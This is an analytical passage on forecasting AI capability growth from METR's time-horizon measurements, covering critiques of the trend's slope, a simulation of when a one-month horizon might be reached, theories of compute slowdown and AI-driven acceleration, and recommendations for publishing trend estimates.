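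A rough calculation shows how much a few extra successes could distort the trend. The range from one to four hours is two doublings, so TH1.0 had about seven tasks per doubling in that range. If the horizon simply moved past each newly solved task, one extra success would lengthen it by about 10%. Two extra successes for the last of our seven AIs would shorten the fitted doubling time from 4.0 to 3.8 months, and seven would add a whole doubling to that AI's horizon. Targeted training could plausibly produce seven extra successes, but one or two lucky ones cannot explain the fast trend.

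shash42 also argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's logistic curve. Overall accuracy, together with the task lengths and a constant steepness of 0.7, was enough to reproduce it. In the discussion below the post, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line against log task length and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success only from tasks near each length, which gave wider intervals but a similar trend. shash42 then leaned towards the view that the logistic curve did not matter, and called the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities the riskier problem.

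The METR employee's explanation was that task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and AIs' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. According to one commenter, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%. If tasks were evenly spread from one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings, each extra percentage point would add about a sixth of a doubling, and the nine points from o3 to Opus 4.5 would add 1.5. That is close to the commenter's own estimate that Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times o3's, or 1.6 doublings. So accuracy does contain most of the information in the trend, but the formula doesn't require accuracy to rise steadily with time. If AIs had stopped improving for a year, the line would have gone flat.

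After the discussion, the recent slope looked much less certain than the long-term one. Defenders of the chart pointed to six years of data and similar trends on other benchmarks. A critic replied that the industry had changed so much that forecasters need the recent trend, which METR could not measure well. Another commenter judged Opus 4.5 to be one or two months ahead of schedule, based on its success rates by task length. Its headline horizon put it four and a half months ahead, and the commenter attributed much of the difference to curve fitting.

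### Witkin's case against the slope

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that contamination and the choice of contractors distort some tasks more than others, and so could change the slope. He therefore rejects the usual defence that inaccurate human times shift only the level.

Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in TH1.0 to the contamination ratings in the original HCAST paper. Eleven of these had public solutions and another ten had public tasks, together making up 60% of the matched families. Contamination on this scale could inflate horizons considerably, but it steepens the trend only if newer AIs benefit more than older ones. Barry's comparison is some evidence against a large effect on the slope, since leaving out the public tasks changed most AIs' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. However, Barry removed only the 34 tasks that METR counts as public, so he could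 have missed contamination in other families that Witkin flagged.

Witkin's argument about expertise bears more clearly on the slope. METR's contractors often worked outside their specialities. He suggests that the right experts would save little time on very short tasks but a great deal on long ones, which would narrow the range of task times and lengthen the doubling time. If experts needed only a fifth of the recorded time on the longest tasks and the full time on the shortest, a seven-month doubling time would become about 8.5 months. The long trend would still hold, but a trend fitted to one year of data could change much more.

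The evidence Witkin cites does not clearly support a compressed scale, though. It includes METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, in which expertise saved a fairly fixed amount of time. If that held generally, correcting for it would make the slope steeper. Witkin also objects that contractors were paid by the hour and so earned more by working slowly, which probably lengthened the times. This would change the slope only if the effect varied with task length.

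Some readers replied that the exponential pattern matters more than the exact minutes, and that METR had found similar trends in other domains. In the comments on Transformer, Witkin answered that other benchmarks share the same faults: annotators often guess how long tasks take humans, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. He accepts that AI is improving at software engineering but thinks the chart is useless for estimating how fast.

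Witkin is right that benchmarks with the same bias cannot confirm one another, which is a serious objection to treating the four-month doubling time as a fact about real work. But "nothing useful" is too strong for the long-run trend, since even a tenfold error that grew steadily with task length would add only about two months to its doubling time. The errors would make the long trend uninformative only if they were far larger than any Witkin documents, or grew quickly with release date. One reader asked him to write down predictions that METR or another group could test, such as how much faster a differently paid group would finish the same tasks. Witkin said he would consider it. Timing specialists on both short and long tasks would test his argument directly, because it predicts that their advantage grows with task length.

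## Carrying both uncertainties into a forecast

Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). They chose this length partly because new employees often start doing valuable work after about a month, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn a company's context as a new employee does.

The simplest forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. Discounting the horizon by a constant factor of five adds another 2.3 doublings.

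| Doubling time | No discount | Fivefold discount |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 18 months (August 2027) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 24 months (February 2028) |
| 7 months | 27 months (April 2028) | 43 months (August 2029) |

At this distance from the threshold, level and slope matter about equally. The discount multiplies the wait by 1.6, and going from a four-month doubling time to a seven-month one multiplies it by 1.75. But the table doesn't show which cells are more likely, and its figures are calculated with a constant slope and discount.

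### A simulation of the crossing date

A simulation can combine all the uncertainties:

1. Resample the tasks and the AIs, refit the trend line, and record its doubling time D and its height h at the newest AI's release date.
2. Draw today's discount k.
3. Draw the drift g, the number of doublings by which the discount grows each month.
4. Draw a shape factor q, the length of each doubling relative to the one before. Growth is exponential if q is 1, accelerates if q is below 1, and slows down if q is above 1.
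5. Compute the number of doublings still needed, N = log₂(167/h) + log₂ k, and the real doubling time at the start, R = 1/(1/D − g). If 1/D − g is zero or negative, record that this draw never reaches the threshold.
6. Compute the wait, which is R × N if q is 1 and R × (q^N − 1)/(q − 1) otherwise.
7. Repeat 10,000 times. Report the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of draws that never reach the threshold.
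8. Run the simulation again with one input fixed at its median, and see how much the range narrows. Do this for each input in turn.

The inputs below are one reasonable choice. The last column shows the wait when one input moves to either end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Median | 80% range | Wait at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in February 2026 | 12 hours | 6 to 24 hours | 32 and 23 months |
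| Discount today | 5 | 2 to 12.5 | 22 and 33 months |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 3 to 6.75 months | 18 and 41 months |
| Growth of the discount | None | −1 to 1 doubling a year | 20 and 44 months |
| Shape factor q | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 21 and 36 months |

Correcting for noise in the human times could lower the horizon below 12 hours, while counting failed human attempts could raise it. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The range for the doubling time covers roughly METR's shortest and longest estimates, and its median is close to what the Epoch Capabilities Index implies. Naam reports that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. But that conversion comes from AIs in METR's sample, so the index isn't independent support for the median.

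The discount and its growth are the least certain inputs. The maintainer study gives a discount of about 6, or about 2 after correcting the human times, while Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI gives 33. The range for q is also a guess, though varying q across it moves the forecast date by about as much as switching between Moss's equally good growth curves.

With these inputs, the median wait for a one-month horizon on real work is about 27 months, which puts the date in the spring of 2028. The 80% range runs from about 13 months to a little over five years, and fewer than 1% of draws never reach that horizon. The doubling time and the drift each move the date by about two years, twice as much as today's discount and more than twice as much as the current horizon. So a larger paired test of drift would narrow this forecast more than measuring the newest AI's horizon precisely would.

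The range for q may be too narrow. In his January note for METR, Kwa points out that the forecasting group AI Futures uses a similar parameter in its timelines model, and that changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for choosing the parameter's value.

### Why level and slope need the same draw

Step 1 takes the horizon and the doubling time from the same fitted line because their errors are related. A trend line pivots around the average release date, so a line that chance has made too steep is usually also too high at the newest AI, and both errors make the forecast date earlier. When the line is too shallow, both errors usually make the date later.

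For a least-squares line, the correlation between the slope and the height at the last release date is

d / √(S/n + d²)

Here d is the time from the average release date to the last one, S is the sum of squared date deviations, and n is the number of AIs. For the earlier example of seven AIs over 15 months, d is 7.5, S is 175, and the correlation is 0.83. The correlation stays between 0.8 and 0.9 for longer evenly spaced series, so collecting more data does not remove it.

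The fitted line in that example ends at 7.2 hours (430 minutes) and would reach 167 hours after another 18 months. The standard error of that 18-month wait is about 3.1 months if a forecaster draws the level and the slope independently, and 4.0 months if the forecaster draws them jointly. Independent draws make the forecast look too certain because they often pair a high level with a shallow slope, and the two errors cancel.

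Forecasters who take a horizon and a doubling time from separate published intervals lose this correlation. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so they can generate the paired draws themselves. The simulated forecast above used a correlation of 0.8.

The forecast should also start from the height of the line instead of the newest AI's own horizon. The seventh AI in the example had a measured horizon of 588 minutes, almost half a doubling above the line. Starting from that measurement would make the forecast date nearly two months earlier because of a difference that may be luck.

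### The sensitivity analysis of Kwa and colleagues

Kwa and colleagues ran a simpler version of this exercise on their original data. For each source of error, they altered the data at random 10,000 times and recorded when the new trend reached 167 hours. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the AIs separately. They also tried ten combinations of task weighting and regularization strength, and multiplied every task length by a random factor based on how much the human times vary.

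The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The analysis gives the interval's upper end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another, but only mid-2030 fits a two-year interval. The interval is fairly narrow because the analysis gave little probability to a doubling time much longer than eight months. Weighting, regularization and random noise in the human times made little difference.

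Using only the AIs from 2024 and 2025 mattered much more. It moved half the probability to late 2026 and 2027, a shift of about two years. That shift is as large as the whole interval from the other errors, and it came from a trend with only seven AIs.

The analysis left out future changes in the trend and the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues wrote that these two factors account for most of their uncertainty. The simulation above includes both through the shape factor, the discount and the discount's drift, which is the main reason its 80% range is more than four years wide instead of two.

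### Testing the slopes against Opus 4.6

On TH1.1, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. A forecast made from o3 can be checked against Opus 4.6, which came out 295 days later.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 5.4 hours | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 10.8 hours | 1.1 |
| 89 days | 20 hours | 0.6 |

The four-month trend comes closest to the measured 12 hours. But if that measurement could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 24 hours, which corresponds to doubling times from 188 down to 83 days. This one measurement cannot distinguish a four-month doubling time from an 89-day one, and it only just excludes 207 days. It does rule out a near-halt, because even if horizons had doubled once a year, Opus 4.6 would have reached only about 3.5 hours, below the 6-hour limit.

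Even the evidence against a 207-day doubling time is weak. Cotra cites METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours, so it includes the 5.4 hours that this doubling time predicts. Using the noise-adjusted horizon of 7.6 hours would reverse the result, because a twofold error around it includes 5.4 hours but excludes 20 hours. The error in o3's horizon adds more uncertainty to the comparison, unless o3 and Opus 4.6 share most of that error.

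The two measurements also used different versions of the fitting code. The 121 minutes come from figures METR published in January, before it corrected the regularization mistake, and the 12 hours come from the corrected code. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut to o3's horizon would lower the three predictions to about 4.3, 8.6 and 16 hours. The 89-day trend's prediction would then be off from the measured 12 hours by a slightly smaller factor than the four-month trend's.

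Only the 207-day slope was a real prediction. METR estimated the 89-day slope from AIs released up to November 2025, so its data already covered most of the test period. A fair test of that slope needs AIs released after the fit and tasks long enough to measure them.

A forecast of a future *measured* horizon must also include measurement error. In January, Cotra put her 20th percentile for the end of 2026 at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40, a range of 1.4 doublings. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, narrowed to the same 60% coverage, would span about 1.6 doublings. Her range for the best measured horizon 11 months ahead was slightly narrower than the uncertainty about one AI that METR had already tested. Someone who forecasts the true horizon can leave measurement error out, but must allow for it when checking the forecast against a measurement.

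### The case for a slowdown

The forecasts so far have estimated the slope from past data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to explain it in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They argue that horizons have grown steadily because AI companies' computing power, or *compute*, has grown steadily, and that horizons will grow more slowly if compute does.

They assume that an AI's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then in the long run

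growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic. ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that follows from 1% growth in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI, so the horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. In their data for OpenAI, the two have in fact grown at nearly the same rate.

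Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so in this theory ε × (1 + r) must have been constant too. If that product stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the slope of the horizon trend.

OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, imply that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues project that this slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% success by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because AI has further to go after the slowdown begins.

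For the same reason, a constant discount causes a longer delay if the slope later falls. Suppose the doubling time is seven months until the start of 2028 and 14 months from then on. An AI trend that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 reaches 167 hours after 30 months with no discount and after 63 months with a fivefold discount. The discount adds 33 months instead of 16 because all the extra doublings come after the slowdown. With a four-month doubling time and no discount, AI would reach the threshold in May 2027, before compute slowed.

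The evidence for the theory is limited. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. A single value of ε explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But they inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does.

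The largest models in the test also gained somewhat less from extra compute. If that pattern is real, slowdowns would cause even longer delays. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

The assumption about research is easier to dispute. The theory makes compute the only input to better algorithms, so it excludes a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems do the research and improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers as an input, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. However, that calculation assumes that research staff grow by 60% a year, as OpenAI's did. If AI can do researchers' work, the supply of research labour could grow much faster.

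A slowdown could also come before 2028. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute, so the paper predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues also thought that training AIs to act as agents might give a one-time boost, although they considered such training more likely to speed up the trend.

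### The case for acceleration

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That counts against the simplest version of the compute theory, but Whitfill and colleagues' theory also includes compute for experiments, which could have grown faster even if training compute did not.

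Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If it is right, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR put the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times after allowing for more than the statistical error in the index.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. Naam cites a competing explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

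Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. Opus 4.6 was close to that range in February. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

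A forecaster can add both possibilities to the simulation by drawing a date at which the slope changes and a factor by which it changes. On a four-month trend with a fivefold discount, the wait is about 24 months. If the slope doubles after a year, the wait falls to 18 months, and if it halves, the wait rises to 37. Uncertainty about the future slope therefore extends the late end of a forecast more than the early end, even when acceleration and slowdown are equally likely.

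### What a published trend should include

Other people can check or reuse a trend estimate only if its publisher gives them enough detail to repeat the fit. ErnestScribbler, for example, had to ask METR for data on who attempted the harder tasks. A useful publication would include:

- **The AIs:** their release dates, the rule for including them, and whether the publisher chose the starting date before seeing the trend.
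- **The tasks:** the number at each length, how many have successful human times, and how the publisher treated failed human attempts. The two diagnostic plots that Fithian recommends belong here.
- **Each horizon:** the success curve, any regularization, the treatment of cheating, and the version of the code. Horizons from different versions should not share a chart without a refit.
- **The slope:** an interval in doublings per month, with a list of what the publisher resampled.
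- **Level and slope together:** the bootstrap draws themselves, or at least the height of the line at a stated date and its correlation with the slope.
- **The influence of single points:** the slope without each AI in turn, and without the newest two or three.
- **The discount:** the AIs and tasks used to measure it, and an interval for its drift.
- **A prediction:** a range for the measured horizon of the leading AI on a fixed date, including measurement error, and the result that would make the publisher abandon the slope.
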